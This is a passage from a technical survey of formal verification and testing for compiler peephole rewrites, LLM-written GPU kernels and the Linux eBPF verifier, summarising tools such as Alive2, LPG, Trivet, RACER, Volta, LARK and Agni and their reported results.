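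LLVM's tests also rejected some good patches. In one case, the code to be optimised adds eight copies of the same one-bit number. The sum is always 0, because one-bit arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 2. An agent's patch returned 0 directly, but failed because the test checked for a longer calculation. LLVM's developers accepted the improvement when Xu and colleagues proposed it.

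Alive2's proof for each program covers every input. But the programs are only a sample of those the patched compiler will process, so passing all of them doesn't prove that the new rule is correct. The researchers also excluded cases that Alive2 could not decide, and dropped tasks with many such cases.

### Generalising a rewrite with a language model

Since agents often write rules that are too narrow, it may help to treat generalisation as a separate job. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, built a system called LPG for this. It starts from one concrete rewrite, such as

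((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 → (x AND 94) XOR 53

where XOR compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. The general rule replaces 173, 94 and 57 with any constants A, B and C, and 53 with (A AND B) XOR C.

LPG uses a language model to replace constants in a rewrite rule with symbols, replace parts of the expression with arbitrary values, and loosen unnecessary conditions. It then tries the rule at other bit widths. It keeps a new version only if Alive2 verifies it and llvm-mca estimates that the new code needs fewer micro-operations.

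With Gemini 3 Pro, LPG generalised 90 of 102 rewrites from LLVM's issue tracker. It generalised 74 of the 81 that involve only integers, while Hydra, an earlier tool that searches through possible rules without a language model, generalised 35. LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 cases and Hydra's in two. One of LPG's successes was a rewrite that an LLVM maintainer had said he didn't know how to generalise. An agent or a person still has to implement each rule in the compiler, and can introduce the mistakes that PeepholeBench found.

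Each Alive2 proof also covers only one integer size, so LPG checks sizes up to 64 bits separately. If Alive2 times out while LPG is replacing constants, LPG halves the sizes and tries again. However, a proof for a small size may not hold for a larger one. For example, shifting an 8-bit number right by 8 places gives poison, so a compiler may replace the result with 0. The same shift on a 16-bit number returns its upper half, so replacing the result with 0 would be wrong.

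### Proofs for every size and every number of loop passes

The September 2026 paper that sets out the refinement rules also presents Trivet, which avoids these bounds by combining a language model with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Trivet tries to prove each rewrite correct and to refute it at the same time. To prove it correct, an ordinary program splits the problem into cases and settles those where the old code returns poison or has undefined behavior. The model, GPT-5.5, then writes the rest of the proof. To refute it, the model suggests an input, and Lean checks whether that input is a counterexample. Trivet rejects any proof that has gaps, adds its own assumptions or changes the statement to be proved.

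One of the rewrites shows how this works for loops. The old code divides n by a and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new code simply divides n by a × b. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the old code calculates 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and the new code gets 100 / 12, which is also 8 after rounding down. Let x be what is left and q the number of subtractions so far. The model found the invariant

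q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each subtraction adds 1 to q and takes 1 from ⌊x / b⌋, so the total stays the same. When x is smaller than b, the loop ends and q is the answer. This covers any number of subtractions.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 rewrites based on real LLVM cases. It proved all 74 valid rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Of the 30 valid rewrites that had fixed sizes and no loops, Alive2 proved 20 within two hours. The researchers chose 15 of those 30 because Alive2 could not settle them in ten seconds, so this comparison is weak evidence about typical rewrites. On the other 15, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first. Alive2 failed to prove a rewrite that replaces "(x / y) × y ≤ x" with "true" for unsigned 32-bit numbers, which Trivet proved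 in under six minutes.

When Trivet divided the proofs into cases, the model proved all 60 valid loop-free rewrites, compared with 47 when it had to write whole proofs by itself. On those 47, using Trivet reduced the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47.

Trivet handles only integer instructions and one simple kind of loop, and it doesn't support memory operations or floating-point numbers. Its results also depend on a formal description of IR in Lean, which the researchers had to extend. If that description is wrong, Lean can accept a proof of a rewrite that breaks real programs.

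The invalid rewrite that Trivet failed to refute replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the multiplication x × n. The rewrite is correct for ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop returns 0 without using x, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this case in its five attempts. Alive2 might well have found it, since the loop never runs in this case, but the researchers did not run Alive2 on the rewrites with loops.

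## GPU kernels checked against a reference implementation

A compiler that optimises integer code usually has to preserve every bit of the result. Programs that run neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs) rarely meet that standard, because making them faster tends to change the last few digits of their results. A GPU kernel (unrelated to an operating system kernel) is a function that thousands of parallel GPU threads run together, each on its own part of the data. Its inputs and outputs are tensors, arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions.

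Vu and Tan (2026) point out in *RACER* that a few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, account for nearly all the computation in a large language model. Engineers rewrite the kernels for these operations for each generation of GPU, number format and kind of workload. A slow but correct version nearly always exists, usually in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, so the only reason to write a new one is to make it faster or cheaper to run. Language models now write many kernels too, and a verifier can check them against the PyTorch version.

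### Comparing outputs within a tolerance

The usual check is a form of differential testing. The tester picks one shape for the tensors, fills them with random numbers, and runs both the new kernel and the reference. If x is a number in the new output and y is the corresponding number in the reference output, the test accepts x when

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|

where a is an absolute tolerance and r is a relative one. KernelBench, a benchmark for model-written kernels, draws five random inputs at a single shape, according to Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, give its common setting as a = r = 0.01. If y = 1, any x from 0.98 to 1.02 passes.

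Without a tolerance, the test would reject nearly every optimised kernel. A fast kernel splits a long sum among many threads and adds the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

### Four ways a bug can pass

Vu and Tan, who work at Northeastern University, studied 82 bugs in GPU libraries and identified four blind spots in this kind of test.

Random inputs rarely include special values, so tests that rely on them can miss errors at those values. For example, the function hardshrink returns 0 for x from −λ to λ, inclusive, and returns x otherwise. The version in attorch, a library of kernels, handles the endpoints incorrectly. With λ = 0.5, it returns 0.5 instead of 0 for an input of exactly 0.5. Inputs on either side of the threshold give correct results.

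A kernel's result can also depend on memory that isn't among its arguments. In the Triton-distributed library, groups of threads add their partial sums to one memory cell, but nothing sets the cell to zero first. If it still holds a number c from earlier use, the result is s + c instead of the correct sum s. Such memory often happens to contain zeros during testing, so the test passes.

The test compares only the declared output, so it misses anything the kernel writes elsewhere. One kernel in the flash-linear-attention library handles 4,096 numbers at a time. When the output has room for only 64, the kernel writes those 64 correctly, then writes another 4,032 past the end, overwriting other memory.

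Finally, a wrong formula can give an answer within the tolerance. The InstanceNorm kernel in FlagGems, another library, stores

s = 1/√(v + ε)

where v is the variance of some numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover the variance later, the kernel should calculate 1/s² − ε. It calculates 1/s² + ε instead, which gives v + 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the result is 1.00002, far inside KernelBench's tolerance. Testing more inputs of this kind would not help, because the error is about the same size each time. Vu and Tan argue that it can still build up over millions of training steps.

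### Turning outputs into expressions

Vu and Tan's tool, also called RACER, runs both kernels on variables instead of numbers (symbolic execution), so each output is an algebraic expression. If the difference between the two kernels' expressions simplifies to zero for every output, the kernels are equivalent. Vu and Tan call this symbolic equivalence checking.

Suppose one kernel calculates t = x + y and returns t × t, while another returns x² + 2xy + y². The difference is

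(x + y)² − (x² + 2xy + y²)

Multiplying out (x + y)² gives x² + xy + yx + y², which is x² + 2xy + y². Everything cancels, so the difference is 0 for every x and y.

This proof assumes exact real arithmetic. On a computer that rounds to 32-bit floating point after every operation, the two kernels can disagree. With x = 5,000 and y = −4,999, the first returns 1. In the second, y² should be 24,990,001, but 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are all even, so it is rounded to 24,990,000 and the kernel returns 0. RACER would still report the two kernels as equivalent. Ignoring rounding lets it accept kernels that only reorder a sum, but it also means that an "equivalent" verdict does not guarantee accuracy.

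RACER checks a pair of kernels in four steps:

1. Compile both to PTX, the lowest-level GPU instruction language that NVIDIA documents. Kernels written in CUDA and Triton, two common languages for this work, both compile to PTX.
2. Give every number in the input tensors its own variable, and do the same for every cell of uninitialised memory.
3. Execute every thread and record the addresses it reads and writes. This exposes writes outside a tensor. It also exposes data races, in which two threads use the same cell without synchronising and at least one of them writes to it.
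4. Simplify the difference for each output with SymPy. If that settles nothing, evaluate both expressions at particular inputs with exact arithmetic, then have Z3 search for an input on which they differ.

An old bug in vLLM, a program for running language models, shows how RACER refutes equivalence. The kernel should rotate pairs of numbers, starting with x₁ and x₂, but it pairs x₁ with x₃. Its first output is cx₁ − sx₃ instead of cx₁ − sx₂, where c and s are entries in tables of cosines and sines. The difference is s(x₂ − x₃), which is 1 when s = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so RACER reports that the kernels are not equivalent and gives those values as the counterexample.

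Simplifying thousands of expressions takes time, so RACER reuses proofs. In a matrix multiplication, for example, every output has the same formula with different variables. RACER proves one case, then checks that renaming the variables turns it into each of the others. For one kernel, 16 proofs covered all 8,192 outputs. On a sample of 40 equivalent kernels, a check took six seconds on average.

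### A complete method for some kernels

RACER returns "unknown" when none of its methods settles the question. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool, Volta, and proves that it is sound and complete for a restricted class of kernels. In this class, the number of threads, the tensor sizes, every memory address and the outcome of every branch must be fixed before the kernel runs. Each thread then follows a fixed, finite list of instructions, so the class excludes the step-counting function used in the undecidability proof.

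The tool still has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Driscoll and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always do this for sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials. Their main example is softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention in language models, in effect subtracts the largest input, M, from every input x before taking exponentials, which avoids very large numbers. This divides the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, exp(M), so the result does not change. Volta verifies this equivalence even though FlashAttention finds M gradually and rescales its running total as it goes.

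Volta only has to run the threads in one order. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if that run reveals no data race or deadlock (threads waiting for one another forever), every other order gives the same result. They checked the proof's central step in Agda, a proof assistant.

The restriction excludes kernels that sort numbers or select the largest ones, because their branches depend on the data. Volta also compares one block of threads in the new kernel with the corresponding block in the reference, so it can't handle a kernel that divides the work among blocks differently. In the experiments, Driscoll and colleagues checked only the first pair of blocks, so their results extend to a whole kernel only if its other blocks behave the same way.

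### What RACER found in published kernels

Vu and Tan ran RACER on 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. For 1,698 of them (70.5%), it proved equivalence in at least one setting and found no sign of a bug in any other. It flagged 197 as possible bugs and timed out on 14. It could not handle the remaining 499 (20.7%), for example because they used instructions or synchronisation patterns that it doesn't model.

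Each proof holds for one launch configuration, meaning one set of tensor sizes and one arrangement of threads. A kernel that RACER has proved correct for rows of 1,024 numbers could still fail on rows of 1,000. The reference may also be wrong. Some references were simple versions drafted by a language-model agent, and others were the same kernel in a different configuration, which could contain the same mistake.

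After reviewing the results, Vu and Tan counted 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. They found six by reading kernels on which RACER had returned "unknown". Maintainers have fixed 29 of the new bugs and acknowledged four, and independent contributors have validated eight. No other team has published a replication, but these 41 outside confirmations are good evidence that many of the bugs are real.

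The table compares how many of the 82 bugs other methods would catch. The "ideal tester" is a hypothetical one that tries every possible input in the right launch configuration, using an independent reference and the usual tolerance. Vu and Tan filled in its column by judging each bug rather than running a test. They did run Volta and compute-sanitizer, NVIDIA's tool for finding memory and synchronisation errors while a kernel runs.

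| Why tests can miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal tester | compute-sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a special input value | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| It depends on memory or settings that tests don't vary | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| It writes outside the output | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other reasons | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

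The 40 bugs in the "other reasons" row that the ideal tester would catch make up almost half of all the bugs. Finding them doesn't require symbolic execution, because a comparison with an independent reference in the right configuration would expose them. The libraries' own tests missed them because they skipped the relevant code, shared the faulty logic or left out the comparison. In one of these bugs, a kernel for an operation with several parallel "heads" used the first head's data for all of them. The main argument for symbolic checking is the other bugs, especially the six whose errors are below the tolerance.

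The comparison includes only bugs that the RACER study found, so it favours RACER and can't show what RACER misses. Volta's low score is compatible with its completeness proof, which covers only its restricted class. In 41 cases, Volta stopped at an instruction it didn't support. In three others, the kernels divided the work among blocks differently, and four needed several kernels run in sequence.

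### Proofs written by agents

RACER's verdicts depend on its own code, SymPy and Z3 all being right. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, reduce this dependence by having language-model agents write proofs for Lean to check. The reference is the PyTorch code itself. Their system, LARK, works in four steps:

1. A conventional program translates the kernel into Lean, using definitions of the GPU's instructions that the researchers prepared in advance.
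2. Lean checks a proof that no two threads conflict over the same memory between synchronisation points. The translator usually supplies this proof, and an agent tries when it can't.
3. An agent divides the kernel into segments, such as the body of a loop, and proves that the segmented version does the same as the original.
4. Agents prove that the segments together calculate what the PyTorch code calculates.

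A fixed program generates the theorem from the task, so the agents can't choose an easier one. If an agent makes a mistake, the proof fails.

The second step can catch bugs that no test reveals. In one matrix multiplication, threads load a slice of data into shared memory, use it, then load the next slice. Before each new load they need a barrier, where all the threads wait for one another. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. On a given GPU, the reads may always finish before the data is overwritten, so the kernel passes every test, but NVIDIA's rules for PTX don't guarantee that order.

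Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark whose lead author is also on the LARK team, with one kernel per task in each language. GLM 5.3, the strongest of four smaller models, proved 10 of the 12 single-operation PTX kernels correct, while the two weakest proved three each. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five kernels that combine several operations, reading an average of 107 million tokens for each. LARK also rejected all 42 deliberately broken kernels, but any sound verifier would do so, and the share of correct kernels it can prove is a better measure of its usefulness.

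LARK then verified nine of ten kernels from widely used libraries and rejected the tenth, a softmax kernel from llm.c, because of a data race. One thread reads a cell that another may be writing, then discards the value, so the race is harmless and comparing outputs can't reveal it. A one-line change removed the race, and LARK verified the changed kernel.

The proofs cover versions of the nine kernels that the researchers rewrote to fit LARK's input format, not the exact code that the libraries ship. For eight of the nine, the rewriting also changed what the code does. For example, one vLLM kernel is designed to work with 4-bit numbers, but the researchers removed the step that unpacks them. LARK also does not accept kernels that use asynchronous copying or atomic updates, which some of the fastest current kernels use.

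The main parts of LARK's trusted base are:

- The Lean definitions of the GPU's instructions. The researchers tested these on real GPUs with random numbers, which exposed one definition that used eˣ where the hardware calculates 2ˣ.
- The Lean version of the PyTorch code. Agents helped to write it, and the researchers tested it against the original but did not prove that the two match.
- A mathematical result from earlier research, that a kernel without data races gives the same answer whatever order its threads run in. LARK relies on this without proving it in Lean.
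- The description of the kernel's inputs and launch configuration, which comes from the task.
- Lean itself, and the program that confirms that the translation matches the kernel's text.

Most of these can be reviewed before anyone writes a kernel, which is LARK's main advantage over reading each new kernel by hand. No independent team has yet published a replication of its results.

LARK's guarantee does not cover writes outside the memory that the host program has allocated, because its model gives the GPU unlimited memory, where such writes do no harm. LARK could therefore certify a kernel with the same fault that RACER detected in the kernel that wrote 4,032 extra numbers.

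Like RACER and Volta, LARK treats numbers as exact reals, so its proofs do not cover rounding or overflow, and they treat an approximate GPU instruction as the exact function it approximates. Zhang and colleagues rely on an ordinary test with a tolerance to catch the resulting errors, so a weak test can still let an inaccurate kernel through.

### Stricter tests

Two studies from 2026 tried to make such tests stricter. In June, Sarkar at Arizona State University tested 24 kernels, 15 correct and nine with bugs he had inserted. He varied the tensor shapes, including awkward sizes such as 1, 3 and 1,025, and compared each output with a 64-bit reference, using a tolerance set for each operation and number format. The tests caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 correct kernels. With another pair of kernels added, the results were the same on five types of GPU.

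One of the bugs appears only when the input doesn't fill a block exactly. Suppose a softmax kernel works on blocks of four numbers but receives only three. It should fill the empty slot with −∞, whose exponential is 0. The faulty version fills it with 0, whose exponential is 1, so the sum that softmax divides by is too large. For three inputs of 0, each output is then 1/4 instead of 1/3. The faulty kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed six of ten at sizes chosen to expose such faults.

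The study doesn't measure how often language models make these mistakes, because Sarkar wrote the bugs himself. Its comparison with the usual test is also doubtful. Sarkar lists all nine faulty kernels as passing that test, including one that omits a factor of 0.5 and so doubles every output. That error would exceed KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 on almost any random tensor.

A tighter tolerance can also reject correct kernels. Shah and Shrestha describe a companion paper in which Sarkar set each tolerance from the errors that correct kernels produce. This raised detection of inserted bugs from 73.2% to 82.4%, but it also raised false rejections from 0 to 20 in 1,882 checks of correct kernels.

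Shah and Shrestha of E3A Healthcare therefore built a verifier in which several checks need no tolerance. One runs a kernel five times and requires identical output each time. Another puts infinities and NaNs in the input and requires the new kernel to return NaN in every position where the PyTorch version does. NaN ("not a number") is what a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0. It normally carries through later calculations, which makes the original error easier to notice.

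An August 2026 study reported results for 2,638 model-written kernels from a public collection called Dr. Kernel. Of these, 39.5% failed at least one check that needs no tolerance, and 62.1% failed at least one check of any kind. KernelBench's usual test accepted 1,487 kernels that the study's verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. With a tolerance a hundred times tighter for 32-bit numbers, the usual test still accepted 1,263 of the kernels that the verifier rejected.

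The 39.5% depends heavily on the NaN check. Of the 1,043 kernels behind that figure, 868 failed it, typically by returning an ordinary number where PyTorch returns NaN or infinity. Without this check, the figure falls to 8.7%, and the share with a violation of any kind falls to 42.9%. Shah and Shrestha argue that a drop-in replacement must match PyTorch on these inputs too. That requirement is reasonable for a general-purpose library, but less so for a program that never receives such values. A proof over real numbers would not settle whether a kernel matches PyTorch on NaN inputs, because NaN is not a real number.

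Other failures are harder to dispute. One matrix-multiplication kernel returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call could overwrite the first result. The collection lists a fourfold speed-up for this kernel, which came from reusing that memory. Another kernel returned NaN when given the ordinary number 1,000,000. Changing the tensor's shape caused failures in 18.1% of the kernels that could be checked this way.

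Calling these kernels "accepted" is also slightly generous, because the collection doesn't record whether they are correct. Shah and Shrestha counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speed-up. KernelBench's usual test rejects about 6% of these kernels. The researchers examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken, eight dependent on the choice of tolerance, and seven outside the scope of the check.

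Shah and Shrestha found fewer problems in a second collection, of 213 CUDA kernels from the company Sakana AI. All 213 failed at least one check, mainly because they support only 32-bit numbers. Excluding precision failures, 20.2% still failed, mostly because they worked at only one shape. Only one kernel gave a wrong value on ordinary inputs. Shah and Shrestha have released their code and most of the individual results, but no independent team has published a replication of their audit or of Sarkar's study.

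## The Linux kernel's static verifier for eBPF programs

The verifier in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, checks without running an untrusted eBPF program whether it may run inside the kernel. Unlike a checker for GPU kernels, the verifier has no reference program to compare against. When someone replaces a loaded program with a new version, the verifier examines only the new version. Acceptance therefore means that the new version obeys a fixed set of safety rules, not that it behaves like the old one.

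### What eBPF programs may do

eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets users add small programs to a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic, measure performance or watch for attacks. Code inside the kernel can reach the whole machine's memory, so a faulty addition could crash the machine or expose its data.

Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C or Rust. A compiler turns them into simple instructions that work on eleven 64-bit registers. The verifier checks these instructions when the user asks the kernel to load the program. If it accepts them, the kernel translates them into the processor's own instructions and attaches the program to an event, such as the arrival of a network packet. Billions of devices run this verifier, according to *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2024).

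Two pages of the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier* and *BPF Design Q&A*, describe the main rules:

- Every memory access must stay within bounds. Before reading from a network packet, for example, a program must compare the position it wants with the end of the packet. Once it has checked that the packet has at least 14 bytes, it may read bytes 12 and 13.
- A program may read only initialised data. The verifier rejects a program that copies a register before anything has written to it, or that reads part of its stack (512 bytes of working memory) before writing there.
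- A program may call only the kernel functions approved for its type, with arguments of the right kind. Packet filters and performance monitors can have different lists.
- Every execution must end.

### Running a program on descriptions instead of values

The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which executes a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Each description stands for a set of values that a register might hold. The analysis is sound only if that set always includes every value the register could hold when the program runs. The set may also include values that never occur, which keeps descriptions short but makes them less precise.

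The verifier describes the number in each register in five ways. Four are ranges of possible values: signed and unsigned ranges for the full 64 bits, and the same two for the lower 32. The fifth records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, the four-bit pattern 01x0, where x is unknown, means the value is 4 or 6.

Every instruction has a rule for updating these descriptions. If a register lies between 2 and 6, adding 10 gives a range of 12 to 16. A branch splits a description in two. If a register lies between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether it exceeds 10, the verifier continues with 11 to 15 on one path and 5 to 10 on the other. The verifier also uses one description to tighten another, so a range of 2 to 6 combined with the bits 01x0 becomes 4 to 6.

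Suppose a program uses a number x, about which the verifier has no information, to choose a slot in a 16-slot array. The programmer first masks x with 15, which is 1111 in binary:

| Step | Range of x | Known bits of x |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Any 64-bit number | None |
| x ← x AND 15 | 0 to 15 | All but the lowest four are 0 |
| Read slot x of the array | 0 to 15, so the verifier accepts | Unchanged |

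The slots are numbered 0 to 15, so the access is safe. This one calculation covers all 2⁶⁴ starting values of x.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

Now suppose that x lies between 0 and 10, and the program calculates y = 10 − x and then z = x + y. The result is always 10, so z is a safe index for an array with 11 slots, numbered 0 to 10. But the verifier describes x and y separately. It records that y also lies between 0 and 10, then adds the two ranges and gets 0 to 20 for z. The known bits allow everything from 0 to 31, so they don't narrow that range. The verifier refuses the access because its range for z includes values above 10.

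Real programs run into the same problem. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. If the first record takes u bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − u, so together they always fit. The verifier calculates that the second record may start as late as byte 800 and be up to 800 bytes long. It concludes that the program might write as far as byte 1,600, and rejects it.

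A programmer can often get round this by adding a redundant check. If the program exits whenever z exceeds 10, the verifier narrows z to the range 0–10 on the remaining path. However, an optimising compiler may remove the check before the program reaches the verifier if it determines that z never exceeds 10.

Other analyses can record relationships between registers, such as x + y = 10, but they take longer and would add a lot of complicated code to the kernel.

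*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 235 reproduced rejections taken from programmers' questions, bug reports, fixes and the kernel's tests. The program had a bug in 191 cases, but in the other 44 (19%) the source code was correct. Of those 44, 18 needed a fix in the compiler, 14 in the system's configuration and only 12 in the verifier. In one of the compiler cases, the program checked a packet pointer correctly, but the compiler merged two branches in a way that made the verifier treat the pointer as an ordinary number. Because the sample is a collection of reported problems, these shares don't show how often the verifier rejects correct programs in general.

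### How the limits force every program to end

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so the verifier accepts only programs that it can follow to the end within a fixed limit. It starts at the first instruction and follows every possible path. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it may explore at most 1 million instructions. A program loaded by a user without special privileges can contain at most 4,096 instructions. The kernel also limits the number of consecutive branches, nested function calls and descriptions that the verifier stores for each instruction.

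The documentation still describes a first pass that rejects all loops, but current kernels accept some. The verifier follows an ordinary loop one iteration at a time, counting the instructions in each iteration toward a limit of one million. With ten instructions per iteration, a loop of 1,000 iterations uses 10,000 of that limit. A loop of 200,000 iterations would need 2 million, so the verifier rejects it even though it would end. The limit guarantees that accepted programs end, but measuring their running time requires a separate analysis.

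Branches can exhaust the budget even faster. A program with 20 consecutive, independent if-statements has 2²⁰ paths, just over a million. The verifier uses state pruning to avoid following most of them. When it reaches an instruction it has visited before, it compares the current descriptions with those from earlier visits. If it has already accepted the rest of the program for x between 0 and 100, it doesn't need to check that code again for x between 5 and 10. The kernel's developers added pruning in September 2014, three days after the verifier's original code (*Making Sense of State Pruning*, Linux Plumbers Conference talk, 2025).

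Pruning works better if the verifier ignores data that the program will not use again. In an example from the documentation, two paths reach the same instruction, one with r0 = 1 and the other with r0 = 0. The instruction overwrites r0, so the difference has no effect, and the verifier only has to continue along one path.

Loops make pruning risky. A program stuck in an endless loop keeps returning to the same instruction with the same descriptions. If the verifier stopped following the path because these descriptions matched those from the previous iteration, it would accept a program that never ends. The verifier therefore uses descriptions for pruning only after it has followed every path from them to an exit.

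The verifier's limits can force programmers to reorganise working code. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a sufficiently complex program can hit any of them. *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, reports that programmers often have to modify a program repeatedly before it satisfies the verifier's constraints. It is also hard to predict whether a program will pass, and the documentation says the only way to find out is to try loading it.

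### Errors in the verifier's own rules

The verifier protects the kernel only if its rules are sound, and some of them have not been. If a rule leaves out a value that can occur, the verifier may approve an out-of-bounds access. Such errors have let unsafe programs into the kernel, and some gave attackers a way to take control of the machine.

A rule for addition can go wrong if it ignores overflow. Suppose an 8-bit register lies between 200 and 250 and the program adds 10. Most results lie between 210 and 255, but starting values from 246 to 250 wrap around to give 0 to 4. A rule that recorded only 210 to 255 would miss those five results. If either end of the range overflows, the kernel's rule for 64-bit addition records that the result could be any value, which is imprecise but sound.

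One reply to such errors is to check the rules by machine. Let f be an instruction and g the verifier's rule for it. For any descriptions a and b, the rule is sound if

f(x, y) is in the set described by g(a, b), for every x described by a and every y described by b

Shachnai and colleagues built Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's C code into formulas and uses an SMT solver to search for a counterexample. They found 27 previously unreported bugs in 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19. Later patches, written for other reasons, fixed them.

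Keeping the proofs up to date was difficult. After each rule, the verifier runs a shared step that uses the five descriptions to tighten one another. As developers made this step more complicated, checking a kernel version went from taking a few hours to 36 hours, and then to weeks without a result. The researchers sped up the proofs by checking each rule separately from the shared step. Six rules failed because they were wrong for some combinations of descriptions. No program could exploit these errors, since the shared step had always removed those combinations before the rules received them, but a future change to that step could have exposed them. Linux's developers accepted patches that made all six rules sound on their own.

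*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that Agni has verified the rules for arithmetic, logic and jumps up to a test version of Linux 7.1. *Automatic Synthesis of Abstract Operators for eBPF* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating sound rules automatically instead of checking handwritten ones.

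Agni's proofs assume that at least one value fits all five descriptions, which may not be true on a path that can never run. Suppose the known bits show that a register is exactly 15, while its range is still 0 to 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the impossible branch and reduced the range to 0 to 10. The shared step then raised the minimum to 15, producing a range from 15 to 10. The verifier reset the register to "any value" and continued along the path instead of abandoning it, so it could reject the program for something that would never happen.

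This problem persisted for more than three years. In one incident, the kernel rejected valid programs from Cilium, a networking and security system, when a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a quick test for contradictions between a value's range and its known bits. If the range is 5 to 11 but the known bits allow only 4 and 12, the test finds that 5 is not allowed and that the next allowed value, 12, is above the range. The path is therefore impossible, and the verifier can skip it. The test added 1.48% to the verifier's running time on average, and Linux has adopted the function that finds the next allowed value.

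### Testing the verifier against running programs

Range rules are only part of the verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found that nobody had done a comprehensive formal study of whether the whole verifier was sound. The verifier's code also changes with every release, so it still needs testing.

Ordinary fuzzing is good at finding crashes but can easily miss a false acceptance. *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (2025), another talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, points out that these errors are usually silent. For example, the verifier might describe a register wrongly in a program that happens to be harmless, so nothing visibly goes wrong.

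Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found a way to expose such errors without writing a specification:

1. Generate a program that takes no outside input and that the verifier accepts.
2. Run it and record the values in its registers.
3. Add a test for a recorded value, followed by a forbidden operation. If a register held 7, the new code says "if this register is 7, write to the read-only register".
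4. Give the new program to the verifier.

The verifier should reject the new program, because the register held 7 during the run. If it accepts the program, its description of the register's possible values must have left out 7. To save time, the tool combines many recorded values into one number and tests that number.

In a month, this method found 15 bugs in about 20,000 lines of code. Twelve could make the verifier accept unsafe programs, and three made it reject safe ones. Two of the twelve allowed a user with limited privileges to take full control of the machine. Two of the 15 were in state pruning, where an error can let an endless loop through. Six were in the range analysis, parts of which researchers had already verified. Sun and Su point out that a formal specification can be incomplete or differ from the code. Developers had fixed ten of the bugs by the time Sun and Su submitted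 their paper.

State embedding can find only errors that its generated programs trigger. *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, by Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, instead compares the verifier's decisions with a written specification to look directly for both false acceptances and false rejections.

The verifier checks that an eBPF program passes valid arguments to a kernel function, but it doesn't analyse the function itself, so even a verifier with no bugs would leave some kernel code unchecked. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that developers increasingly add such functions to get round the verifier's restrictions, which also bypasses its safety guarantees.

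### Proofs that sharpen the analysis

Making the verifier more precise usually means adding code to the kernel, which creates more places for errors. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a system called BCF that keeps most of the new code outside the kernel. It runs only when the ordinary analysis can't show that an operation is safe.

For the index z = x + (10 − x), the verifier would pause and write down the condition under which the access could fail:

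0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and x + (10 − x) > 10

An SMT solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that no x satisfies this condition. The proof here is short because x + (10 − x) simplifies to 10, and 10 is not greater than 10. The solver sends the proof to the kernel, where a small program checks each step. If the proof is valid, the verifier corrects its description of z and continues. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, mostly because the eBPF program converts between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

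A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, has the compiler prepare the proofs in advance and store them with the program. VEP, by Wu and colleagues, instead has programmers annotate their code with the facts needed to prove it safe.

With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected (79%). Alexei Starovoitov (2025), replying on the kernel's mailing list, asked why the published collection had about 1,500 files instead of 512. Sun (2025) answered that many of the 1,588 files were compiled from the same source code with different settings, and that the 512 were those that led the verifier through different analyses. The 79% is a success rate on known rejections, so it doesn't show how many new programs would benefit.

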